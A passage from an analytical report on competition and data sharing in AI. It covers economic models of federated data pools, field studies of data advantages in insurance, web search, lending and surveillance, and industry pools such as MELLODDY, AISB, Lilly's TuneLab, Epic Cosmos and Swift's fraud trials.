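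Dorner and colleagues also simulated the fines while training models to recognise handwriting and judge the sentiment of tweets. When fines were high enough, members did best by adding almost no noise, and most honest members paid little. But an honest member with unusual data, such as an insurer that covers only antique cars, would look dishonest and might be fined repeatedly.

If members can't exchange money, the coordinator can send a less accurate result to any member whose figures look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found an error in their proof that this works. They found it while using a language model to help check the paper's results in Lean, a proof-checking language. A member that ignores the shared result doesn't care how inaccurate its copy is, so the penalty doesn't deter it from sabotaging the others. The corrected theorem assumes that every member relies on the shared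 result at least a little. This assumption is least safe for a firm like A, which loses only 0.7 points of accuracy if it ignores the pool.

Competition also reduces more ordinary contributions. Nguyen and colleagues model organisations that can generate synthetic data, at their own expense, to fill gaps in what the shared model has learned. In their image-recognition experiments, stronger competition led members to generate less data and reduced their total benefit. Payments that compensated members for helping their rivals partly reversed these effects.

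### Who joins and who runs the pool

These models suggest that firms with similar amounts of data will pool most readily, especially if the task is hard and their products differ. A firm with a large lead will stay out, ask for payment or insist on terms that preserve its lead. It can still lose that lead if smaller rivals pool without it. For example, ten firms with 1,000 records each would together match A's error rate of 28.1%.

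Competing firms may need an organiser to pool their data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models two firms that learn by putting robots to work. In this model, keeping data private is always an equilibrium, even when both firms would prefer to share, because neither gains by offering its data alone. A neutral organiser can coordinate sharing among firms of similar size, as in MELLODDY, a pool of large drug companies. A large firm may prefer to run the pool itself, as Eli Lilly does with TuneLab, which offers Lilly's models to smaller biotech companies. The large firm can then choose how good a model the others receive.

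An organiser might also be an AI vendor that sells to the members' customers, but the models of federated learning treat the coordinator as neutral. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) comes closer to this case by modelling a firm that decides how much data to share with a competing AI provider. The provider then decides whether to fill the gaps with data from outside experts. If it would fill them anyway, withholding data protects the firm less. In a pool, a vendor could learn from every member's updates and become a stronger competitor than any of them, so members would need a contract that limits how it may use the finished model.

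These models also omit new firms. In the earlier example, ten banks cut their error rate from 15.8% to 8.9% by pooling their data. An entrant with 100,000 records, as many as each bank holds, could have matched any of them before the pool formed, but would now make 1.8 times as many errors as they do. A pool that puts its members on an equal footing can therefore entrench them as a group, unless it admits newcomers on reasonable terms.

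The models also assume that every firm starts with only its own data. Most firms now start from a foundation model, a general model that they adapt to their own task. If this gives A and B a head start worth 100,000 records each, their error rates are 15.4% and 15.8%, and A's lead shrinks from 22 points to a third of a point before they share anything. A becomes more willing to pool, and would do so if *γ* were below 0.19 instead of 0.06, but B now gains less than half a point from pooling. Pools should therefore matter most for kinds of data that are rare in foundation models' training data, such as unpublished results of drug experiments.

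## Field studies of how data advantages affect competition

How long a data lead lasts depends on how much a product improves with more data and how many customers switch when it does. Economic models have to assume values for both, but economists have measured them in car insurance, web search, lending and a few other markets. Their results bear on the four conditions for a discount to entrench a vendor: the discount brings in data that rivals lack, the data improves the product, the better product wins customers, and rivals cannot find a substitute for the data.

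### A discount for drivers who accept tracking

Car insurers were trading discounts for data years before AI vendors did. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that let drivers opt in to a short period of tracking for a chance to earn a discount on later premiums. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), this was the first major programme of its kind in American car insurance, and the data covered more than a million customers. Jin and Vasserman matched the insurer's records with the prices its competitors offered.

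Jin and Vasserman studied an auto insurer that let drivers opt in to having their driving tracked. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who did became 30% safer while they were tracked. Their premiums fell and the insurer's profits rose. Using a model of how drivers choose insurers and how insurers set prices, Jin and Vasserman estimate large gains in both profit and overall welfare. But many drivers were reluctant to join, which forced the insurer to offer large discounts and limited how much of the benefit it could keep afterwards.

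The discount brought in data that competitors lacked, which supports the first condition. The data wasn't cheap, though, which fits models of data externalities. In those models, a buyer gets data cheaply when it reveals something about other people, but one driver's braking reveals little about another's.

Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that would let drivers take their tracking data to other insurers. Fewer drivers ended up in the programme, and consumers were worse off. Suppose a safe driver costs an insurer $500 a year in claims, and insurers that can't tell safe drivers from risky ones charge $600. One insurer pays the driver $60 to accept tracking, learns that the driver is safe, and then charges $580. The driver is better off, and the insurer earns $80 a year from then on. If competitors could see the data, they would bid the premium down towards $500, and the insurer couldn't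 recover its $60. It would therefore stop offering the payment, and the driver would keep paying $600. In the simulation, tracking fell but didn't disappear.

An insurer uses tracking data mainly to set the price for the driver who supplied it, whereas an AI vendor wants logs that improve a model for everyone. Collard-Wexler (2019), discussing the paper, drew a similar contrast between speech recognition, which depends on the total number of people using an assistant, and insurance, which has always required information about the individual customer. The insurance results therefore provide little evidence on whether a discount can start a data flywheel.

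The insurer also benefits from the decision to opt in itself, because it helps identify safe drivers. An AI vendor benefits less when the customers who opt in are those with the least sensitive data.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Web search is the usual example of a market with a data flywheel, because each click helps a search engine decide which links to put first. Google has about 90% of the market worldwide. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured both how much data improves results and how much users care about the improvement.

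For the first part, Allcott and colleagues used search logs from Microsoft's Bing. They sampled 43,991 search terms that had no record on Bing in the previous year, and followed each for a year as people began to search for it. Bing changed the order of the links as clicks came in, and more people then clicked on the top one. The researchers counted only the improvement that came from a change in the top link, because otherwise people losing interest in a news story would have looked like a decline in quality.

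They found that each doubling of past searches raises the click rate by roughly the same amount. With Google's data, the share of Bing searches in which the user clicks on the top link would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Their formula also gives a rough idea of what a smaller search engine would gain, if it had an equally good algorithm:

| Data the search engine has | Searches with a click on the top link |
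|---|---|
| 0.1% of Bing's | 18.6% |
| 1% of Bing's | 20.0% |
| 10% of Bing's | 21.7% |
| All of Bing's | 23.5% |
| Bing's and Google's | 24.8% |

The smallest search engine would gain about 6 percentage points from having both companies' data, nearly five times as much as Bing would gain from Google's data. This estimate extrapolates the formula a long way, so the upper rows are less reliable than the lower ones.

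The second part of the study was a field experiment with American desktop users in 2024. Of the 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, 1,461 met the study's criteria and stayed to the end. For some of those who moved from Google to Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so the lowest-ranked links on each page came first. These users gave Bing lower ratings, but its market share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

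Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule that gives Bing all of Google's search and click data. In the simulation, the data improved Bing slightly, but Google kept 88.9% of the American desktop market, the same share as before, and users gained about a cent each per year. Even when the researchers assumed that users respond to quality as strongly as the estimates allow, sharing data had a small effect compared with removing users' inertia and misperceptions.

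Allcott and colleagues describe the part about data as more speculative than the rest, since it relies on strong assumptions and covers only new search terms. The experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder.

### Paying people to try the other product

Payments led far more users to switch than quality did. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing when they chose again after the payments ended. For every 100 people offered the money, about 19 stayed, at a total cost of $580, or roughly $30 per person who stayed.

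In an exit survey, two thirds of the users who had actively decided to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24% if users knew how good it was, were attentive and could switch without effort.

Inertia also kept some users on Bing. Another group received $10 to use Bing for only two days, with no reminder to switch back. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using it. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, slightly more than the 38% who said they preferred Bing.

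A discount in exchange for data could therefore help a latecomer even if the data were worthless, because it gets customers to try the product. This makes the growth of a service like Meta's contributor tier hard to interpret. If Meta gains customers over the next year, the cause may be a data flywheel, in which the logs improved its model, or it may be that programmers who came for the price found the model better than they expected.

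### Rare searches at a small search engine

Allcott and colleagues studied how Google's data would affect the second-largest search engine. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied Cliqz, a much smaller search engine based in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran one algorithm on 5,000 search queries, varying only how much of its data on past searches the algorithm could use, from 0.1% to all of it. Two research assistants and more than 500 online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which company had produced each result.

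For popular queries, quality stopped improving once the algorithm had about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising with all of the data, and Cliqz was well behind both larger companies. Rare queries, defined as those that people in the sample searched for about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic.

This is the cleanest evidence for the second condition, because only the data changed. However, the method probably exaggerates the effect for rare queries. Cliqz imitated a search engine with less data by scaling down the number of past clicks on each link and rounding down to a whole number. A link with one past click therefore disappeared as soon as the data fell below 100%, whereas a real search engine with half as many users would still have about half of those links. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates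 conservative for other reasons, including that Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, which would have made the search results worse.

The study concludes that more competition in search requires large companies to share data, but that sharing alone is probably not enough. The experiment leaves open whether Cliqz, given Google's data, could have matched Google on rare queries. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

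### Why the search results seem to conflict

Klein and colleagues favour mandatory data sharing, while Allcott and colleagues expect little from it. They disagree less about the learning curve than their policy views suggest. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses data from Yahoo. Allcott and colleagues read its results as showing that Yahoo's click rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points as the number of past searches for a term grows from one to 5,000. Their own formula for Bing implies a rise of 6.1 points for the same increase, so their doubts about data sharing don't come from an unusually flat curve.

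A larger difference is who receives the data. Bing already has a lot of data, and only 39% of its searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year. Whether a query is rare depends on the size of the log. A query that Cliqz saw once a week might reach Google thousands of times, so Google's logs would fill many more gaps for Cliqz than for Bing.

The two teams also measured different outcomes. Klein and colleagues paid people to judge search results carefully, which is not how most people search. An ordinary user with a default search engine may never see a competitor's results, however good they are. Better data could have closed much of the gap in Cliqz's ratings without gaining it many users.

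Work by Schäfer and Sapi suggests that the data advantage of a company like Google is larger than either estimate. They find that a search engine learns faster from many users when it has more data on each of them. Allcott and colleagues don't account for this effect because they count only how often people have searched for a term. The finding also implies that a leading search engine could share anonymous logs and keep part of its lead, because the recipient could not link searches by the same person.

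Old search records seem to be worth less than new ones. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) cites research by Chiou and Tucker, which found that users' click rates didn't change when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual users' data to 90 days. A leading search engine's archive may therefore protect it less than its steady supply of new searches does.

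### Losing access to a leader's data

Lei and colleagues tested whether a company can replace a market leader's data with its own. They worked with a large Chinese technology company that showed users suggested search phrases as they typed. The company took some of these suggestions from a leading search engine and generated the rest itself. For 108 days, it removed the search engine's suggestions for a random subset of 2.3 million users.

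On average, users who lost the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last three or four. It was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more of its own data. Lei and colleagues infer that relying on the leader had been slowing the company's own learning. A test that lasted only a few weeks would have made the leader's data look about twice as valuable as it later proved.

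The effect on the search results users were looking for was also smaller than the effect on suggestions. A 10% drop in clicks on suggestions led to a drop of about 1.9% in clicks on the top search result. At that rate, the average loss of 4.6% would reduce clicks on the top result by less than 1%.

These findings are evidence against the fourth condition, that rivals cannot obtain a substitute. But the partner company was small only in comparison with the leader. About 100 million people a month used its search suggestions, so it could gather replacement data quickly. A start-up with 10,000 users might take years to do the same, or might never manage it.

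### Longer histories and more products

In a 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts, Bajari and co-authors separated the effect of collecting data over a longer time from the effect of having more products in a category. As Klein and colleagues note, the forecasts improved as Amazon collected data over a longer time, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category generally did little for accuracy.

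This bears on the second condition, and suggests that the number of customers or records can be a poor measure of a firm's data advantage. A vendor that already has logs from a thousand small web developers may learn little from the next thousand, but could still learn something from a second year of logs from one large bank's software team. Logs from new customers could also be more useful than this suggests. Sales of one umbrella may be little help in predicting sales of another, but a fix for one company's software often works in another's.

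### Open banking and new lenders

Banks have long had exclusive use of their customers' transaction records, which helps them judge who will repay a loan. This can keep out new lenders, even those with lower costs. Suppose half of all small businesses cost a lender £2 in defaults for every £100 it lends, and the other half cost £10. A newcomer that can't tell them apart needs to charge at least £6 to cover the average loss. The bank can tell them apart, so it charges the safe businesses £5 and keeps them. The newcomer, charging £6, gets only the risky ones and loses £4 on every £100 it lends.

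Open banking lets customers share their records with other lenders and with financial technology (fintech) companies. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, examined policies in 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted open banking by October 2021. Investment in new fintech companies rose after adoption, with no sign of a rise beforehand. An earlier 2022 version, by Babina, Buchak and Gornall, put the increase in venture capital at 50%. The increase was larger in countries where people were more willing to trust fintech companies with their data.

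The clearest evidence on lending comes from the United Kingdom, where the policy for businesses covered only those with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared eligible and ineligible firms before and after the policy began. Eligible firms formed more new relationships with non-bank lenders, and those that did paid less interest. Firms that had already borrowed were the most likely to get new loans, so the policy did less for firms that banks had never served.

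Of these studies, this one gives the strongest support for the fourth condition. Rivals had no good substitute for the records while only the bank could use them, and entered once customers could share them. However, venture investment measures money going into start-ups rather than market share, and countries choose when to adopt the policy, perhaps when the industry is about to grow anyway.

Data sharing can also hurt people who decline to share. A lender may assume that a customer who keeps records private is less likely to repay, even if the customer simply values privacy. In a model calibrated to the UK, Babina and colleagues found that the benefits of competition outweigh this harm even for customers who decline. They add that when many people decline for privacy reasons, lenders can learn little about a customer's ability to repay from a refusal.

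Open data has helped newcomers outside finance too. Lei and colleagues cite Nagaraj's finding that access to public images from Landsat, NASA's satellite mapping programme, led to more gold discoveries, especially by new entrants.

### Government data and Chinese AI firms

A company can also get exclusive data by working for the organisation that holds it. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. These contracts often gave them access to surveillance video, which they could use to train their algorithms.

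Beraja and colleagues compared companies that won data-rich government contracts with companies that won other government contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the agency awarding it was in an area where the government had bought more high-resolution cameras than in the median area. Both groups had a government customer and the money and reputation that came with it, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the data. Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to about two additional commercial software products per company. The companies also produced more government software, so they had not simply moved staff from government to commercial work.

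The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. Beraja and colleagues also found that other benefits, such as easier access to capital or better political connections, could not explain the result. Still, the number of cameras is only a proxy for the video that a company received, and the outcome is a count of registered products, which does not measure their quality or sales.

Of the evidence for the second condition, this study is the closest to AI development because the companies trained AI systems on data that the public could not get. It also shows a firm using data from one market to develop products for another, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of connected markets. For example, a company that runs software for a national health service might gain an advantage in selling medical models to private hospitals if its contract lets it reuse the data or the trained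 model.

### Data that someone has to pay for

The estimated effects of data sharing range from harmful in car insurance to negligible in search and helpful in lending. Much of this variation probably comes from how firms get the data. A bank records payments because it has to process them, and a search engine records clicks as people search. Both would keep collecting this data if they had to share it. Data from tracking drivers exists only because an insurer pays for it, and the insurer pays less if its competitors will benefit.

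AI logs can fall into either group. Meta's contributor logs are like the insurer's data, but a vendor that trains on subscribers' conversations by default gets its data much as a search engine does. A sharing rule that covered both could reduce the supply of logs like Meta's while making logs like the vendor's more widely available.

Exclusive data seems to protect a market leader most when it describes a particular customer or an unusual case. A borrower's payment history is the best evidence of whether that borrower will repay, and millions of other people's histories are a poor substitute. For popular searches, however, even a small company soon had all the data it could use. The same is probably true of common programming tasks, for which a lot of public material already exists.

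### From search to general AI models

Rare requests may be less of a problem for a language model than for a search engine. A search engine learns which link to show mostly from clicks on the same query or similar ones, so it performs poorly when those clicks are few. A language model can often handle a request that nobody has made before, because it has learned from related text. The 74% of traffic where Cliqz fell short therefore probably overstates how much of a new AI vendor's work would suffer from a lack of logs. The comparison is closer in fields where the related text is also private, such as an insurer's internal procedures.

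Customers probably respond more to quality in AI than in search. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of search users never reconsider their default, and because search is free, users get no bill that might prompt them to. A company that spends $50,000 a month on a coding model has good reason to test alternatives, and it can often switch easily. This strengthens the link between a better model and more customers, which was weak in search. Whichever vendor has the better model benefits, so the stronger link could speed up the cycle of more customers, more data and better models for either a leader or a latecomer. People who use a free chatbot that came with their phone are more like Google's users.

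Small improvements can also be worth more in AI than in search. Google's data would add 1.3 percentage points to the share of Bing searches that end in a click on the top link, and most people wouldn't notice. But suppose a coding agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and new logs raise this by the same 1.3 points. Its success rate on jobs of twenty independent steps would rise from 36% to 47%. A company that pays for finished jobs would notice that and might change vendors.

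## Data pools in drug discovery, health records and payments

A few data pools among drug companies, hospitals and banks are far enough along to compare with what the models of pooling predict about who joins, who sets the terms and who gains the most. The evidence is skewed towards success, though, because companies that tried to share data and gave up rarely write about it, and most of the measurements below come from a pool's members or the firm that runs it.

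### Ten drug companies with secret tests

Before a chemist makes a molecule, a model can predict whether it will act on a certain protein, how the body will absorb it and whether it is toxic. The training data comes from assays, laboratory tests that drug companies run by the thousand and keep secret. From 2019 to 2022, ten of these companies trained such models together in MELLODDY, a project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Heyndrickx and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *MELLODDY*. Together, the ten companies held more than 2.6 billion measurements from over 40,000 assays on 21 million compounds.

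The companies test for different things, and a list of one company's assays would reveal to the others which diseases it is working on, so they divided the model in two. The lower part turns a molecule's structure into numbers useful for many predictions, and all ten companies trained it together. The upper part turns those numbers into a prediction for a particular assay, and each company kept its own version private. After every training step, the platform combined the companies' updates under cryptographic protection, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023).

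Each company had the shared part of the model and its own private part, so none could obtain a complete model of everyone's chemistry. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported that members could use any predictions that came out of the project during its three years.

Secrecy made even testing the model difficult. A fair test uses molecules that were not in the training data, but a molecule that one company held back for testing might be nearly identical to one that another company used for training. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not compare their full lists to find such pairs, because the similarity between two companies' molecules was itself sensitive. They needed a method that each company could apply alone to divide its molecules into training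 and test sets.

All ten companies in MELLODDY ended up with slightly better models. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that MELLODDY closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a molecule is active, and 2% for predictions of a quantity. A company whose yes-or-no model scored 0.70 out of 1 would have moved to about 0.71.

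The models improved more on conformal efficiency, which reflects how often a model can give a single answer at a given level of reliability. It rose by a median of 12%. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) argues that ordinary scores miss gains on kinds of molecules that nobody in the test has measured, which matter a good deal to chemists looking for new drugs.

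Heyndrickx and colleagues also found much larger improvements for safety tests and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug) than for other tasks. Most drug companies run similar tests of these properties, but only one may have an assay for an unusual protein. Adding data kept helping, with diminishing returns.

The illustrative learning curve predicts that a firm contributing a tenth of a pool's records would cut its errors by 44%, far more than 4%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. The curve treats all records as equally informative, but a company evidently learns much less from another company's tests on other proteins than from its own tests.

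Companies that put in a lot of data "didn't get much out", while those that put in a little got more, Andrew Buchanan told Amsen (2026) for *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Buchanan used to work at AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies. His account matches what the models predict, but it is one person's summary and comes without figures.

The large contributors may have joined MELLODDY to learn about federated learning, even if they expected little from the resulting model. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca described the project to Amsen as an experiment to understand the technology. So MELLODDY is only weak evidence that a firm with a lot of data will keep contributing year after year. The project was also hard to set up. In hdpharm's blog post *Paper comment* (2023), a former student of the project's leader admires what it achieved but recalls a "painful process" at the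 start.

### A protein model that its members own

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network is a more recent data pool among drug companies. Its first project improved OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein with a molecule attached. Drug designers want to know how a candidate drug fits into its target protein, and public data on this is scarce. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug.

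Apheris, a Berlin company, coordinates the network and supplies its software. It says the network has nine large drug companies as members, which choose the projects they join. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the OpenFold3 project. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them in October 2025, as Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced. Each of the five companies contributed several thousand structures.

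The gains, published in 2026, were much larger than MELLODDY's. The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the share of molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The model scored 10 or 11 percentage points higher than the best public one.

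By MELLODDY's measure, the AISB project closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. But MELLODDY's baseline was models that each company had trained on its own proprietary data, while the AISB baseline was a public model trained on no proprietary data. Training on any one company's structures would therefore have produced some of the improvement. The pooled model beat every version that a single company had trained alone, so pooling helped, but it probably added much less than 18 points.

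A company may not need other companies' data to improve a model's predictions for a particular protein. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes how its staff trained OpenFold3 on ten structures of one human enzyme. The original model had placed the drug molecule badly. The retrained model placed it correctly and also did better on 17 other structures that it had not been trained on. The run took 20 hours on one chip and cost less than $100. A pool is more useful when a company starts work on a protein for which it has no structures.

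AISB's contract gives the companies that took part in the project ownership of the model and its weights, and each company decides which computations may run on its data. Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold* quotes a *Nature* report that there were no plans to make the model available to anyone else. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public version of OpenFold3, but in its current published terms, Apheris promises the new model only to participants.

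Four companies have since begun a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. AstraZeneca is new, while AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson were among the five companies in the first round. Those three found the first round useful enough to contribute again, which is better evidence of its value than a test score published by the organiser.

### Lilly's models in exchange for data

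Eli Lilly launched its own pool, TuneLab, in September 2025. Selected biotech companies can use Lilly's models for free to predict properties such as solubility and toxicity. In return, they train the models on their own data and send back the updates. According to DCAT's *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*, the models draw on experiments with hundreds of thousands of molecules, and Lilly says the underlying research cost more than $1 billion.

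Lilly decides which companies can join. About a dozen start-ups had joined at the launch (Buntz, 2025). More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had interviewed and accepted about 50, according to Amsen. The interviews cover how rigorous an applicant's science is and whether it suits the programme.

Customers of Revvity Signals, which sells laboratory software, can apply through it. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* sets out the terms. A biotech that works on small molecules must contribute at least 1,000 experimental results a year, such as five tests on each of 200 molecules, and old results count. Lilly also asks for the applicant's experimental protocols to check that the data is compatible with its own. The biotech's data stays in its own cloud account, and outside firms that Lilly selects combine the model updates and send back the new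 version.

A biotech that contributes a little data gets a much more accurate model in return. Suppose Lilly has 500,000 records and 50 biotechs add 1,000 each. On the illustrative learning curve, Lilly's error rate falls from 10.6% to 10.3%, while a biotech that had only its own records goes from 50% to 10.3%.

Lilly is unlikely to run TuneLab for a third of a percentage point. It may gain more from the variety of the biotechs' data, because they often work on unusual molecules, and a model is least reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data. Engkvist told Amsen that the diversity of the data is the bottleneck. TuneLab also introduces Lilly to promising companies. Many biotechs eventually sell or license their drugs to a large firm, so Lilly can profit when they get better at their work. In the models of pooling, a leader refuses to share when the other firms compete closely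 with it, but these biotechs mostly don't compete closely with Lilly.

Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* notes that Lilly claims no rights in what its partners discover, but that the partners make Lilly's own models stronger. How much stronger is unclear, because Lilly and its partners focus mainly on access and security when they describe TuneLab, and give nothing like AISB's before-and-after figures.

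A TuneLab member would also keep less than an AISB member if its participation ended. Under the Revvity arrangement, it gets a free one-year software licence and a starter pack of credits for running models, after which it can buy more. If Lilly closed the programme, the biotech would keep its data but might lose the models it had helped to train. An AISB company that left the network would still own the weights from any project it had joined.

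### Hospital records held by a software vendor

Epic, whose software stores patient records for many of the largest American health systems, has built a much bigger pool called Cosmos. Health systems that join contribute their records, with patients' identities removed, and can use the combined data for research. Copies of the records go into one database that Epic runs and uses to train models, so Cosmos does not use federated learning.

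Waxler and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, described the first large models built from Cosmos, which by then covered 300 million patients from 310 health systems. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and trained models of up to a billion parameters to predict the next event. They used the histories of 118 million patients, with 115 billion events in all. Such a model can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, for example, by generating many possible futures for the patient and counting how often a heart attack occurs.

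On 78 tasks, Waxler and colleagues' models generally matched or beat specialised models trained for one task each. To measure how much a hospital gains from pooling, one would instead want to compare them with a model trained on that hospital's records alone. But accuracy kept improving as the team increased the amount of data and model size together, which suggests that a single hospital would struggle to build anything as good.

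Cosmos grew so large partly because contributing is easy. An Epic customer's records are already in Epic's software and format, so a hospital would save very little effort by free-riding. To match Cosmos, a competing software vendor would need hundreds of agreements and would have to convert the data. Epic can also offer doctors a finished model in the software they use all day. In both respects, Epic is more like a vendor collecting logs from its customers than a neutral coordinator.

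Cancer centres in the United States are building federated pools, which leave the records where they are. The Cancer AI Alliance, whose members include Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering, sends models to each centre to train on its records. The alliance says software at each centre connects to a central system that coordinates the work. This gives the centres more control than Cosmos does and lets them study cancer in more depth, but their pools cover fewer patients.

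Federated projects have also moved slowly. The US National Cancer Institute's page *Federated Learning* (2026) describes an early pilot with two other institutions and a 2025 test of the network's connections with three cancer centres. In 2026 the institute is paying four centres to combine adapters, small add-ons that adjust a large model to local data without retraining all of it. Epic, by contrast, had hundreds of health systems on one platform before it trained any models.

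### Fraud that crosses between banks

Banks have a strong reason to pool data on fraud, since a thief may move stolen money through accounts at five banks in an hour. Swift, a cooperative that banks own and use to send one another payment messages, is a natural coordinator because it already connects them and does not compete with them for depositors.

In September 2025 Swift reported on trials with 13 banks, using technology from Google Cloud. In one, the banks checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time without revealing their customers' data. In the other, they used federated learning to train a shared model to spot unusual payments. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data.

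This is the largest gain that any of these pools has reported, and also the least certain, because the banks used ten million artificial transactions. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on how the designers distributed the fraud among the banks. A model that learns from all the banks has a large advantage if every scheme passes through several of them, but only a small one if most schemes hit a single bank. Swift planned to continue with real transactions, which would be a much better test.

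A real system would also raise questions that a trial can leave open, such as whether a bank that has spent heavily on fraud detection would share the benefit with a smaller competitor. It might not want to, but fraud is unusual in that a bank can gain when its rivals get better at stopping it, because stolen money that a rival stops will not reach the first bank's accounts.

### Who keeps the model

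The pools differ most in what a contributor can take away.

| Pool | Contributors | Who coordinates | What contributors get | Who controls the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | A project with outside technology partners | Better predictions for their own tests | No one firm; each kept part of its model private |
| AISB, first project | Five drug companies | Apheris | The improved model | The five companies |
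| TuneLab | Lilly and about 50 biotechs | Firms that Lilly selects | Free use of Lilly's models | Lilly |
| Epic Cosmos | More than 300 health systems | Epic | Use of the data for research | Epic |

Peers control the model in the first two pools, and a much larger company controls it in the other two. The large company's terms are not necessarily worse for a small contributor. A biotech with 1,000 results would add almost nothing to AISB, where members each contribute thousands of protein structures, but Lilly lets it use models that it could never have built. The biotech then depends on Lilly, which chooses the other members and can change the programme.

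Another arrangement leaves coordination to a firm with no stake in the model. FAITE, a pilot among five drug companies, uses federated learning to predict the properties of antibodies and other biological drugs. The law firm Faegre Drinker acted as its independent broker. It collected information from each company and gave the group only anonymised analyses, according to its *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). A law firm won't use what it learns to sell drugs or software. It can also watch for problems under antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

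### Free-riding in practice

None of these pools appears to use the payments or weaker models that economists have proposed as incentives. They mostly deal with free-riding through entry rules, which set who may join and what each member has to contribute.

The five companies in the OpenFold3 project agreed on common standards for data quality before training began. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each company used 16 chips and no round could finish until all five had sent their updates, so that a company with faster machines would not influence the model more than the others. A company that wasn't ready had to wait for the next cycle. These rules suit firms of similar size and would be harder to apply to a pool with one very large firm and many small ones.

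Companies with equal computing power can still contribute data of unequal quality. A company could contribute structures from projects it abandoned years ago and withhold those from its most promising drug, and the others would have trouble noticing. TuneLab's minimum has a similar weakness, because a biotech that has supplied its 1,000 results gains little by supplying more. The minimum may still work well enough, since most of these results already exist and take little effort to share.

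BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that the technical risks of joining are falling, but that it is still unclear how many companies will take part when their most valuable data would help other participants. The largest firms have so far behaved roughly as the models predict. Drug companies of similar size have pooled data with each other, while Lilly, which has far more data than the biotechs, shares on terms it sets.

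### Companies outside the pools

A start-up that can't get into AISB or TuneLab has to work with public models. If it uses OpenFold3, it starts about 18 points behind the five AISB companies in placing drug molecules. With the best public alternative, the gap is 10 or 11 points. The gap could grow if the members keep adding data.

Public data could narrow the gap between companies in a data pool and those outside it. After working on MELLODDY, Engkvist suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it than to attempt more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca is taking part in one such project, Ligand-AI, led by Pfizer and the non-profit Structural Genomics Consortium. Another, OpenBind, hopes eventually to publish half a million structures of proteins with small molecules attached, about 25 times as many as the five AISB companies used.

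Producing public data jointly avoids some of the problems of pooling, because no member has to reveal old secrets and outsiders benefit as much as members. But it costs more, because someone has to run the experiments. Drug companies would also keep their private structures and could add them to any model trained on the public data. AstraZeneca has joined both Ligand-AI and AISB Bind, so it will have the public data as well as a model that most of its competitors can't use.

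## Whether customer data yields better domain models, and who holds them

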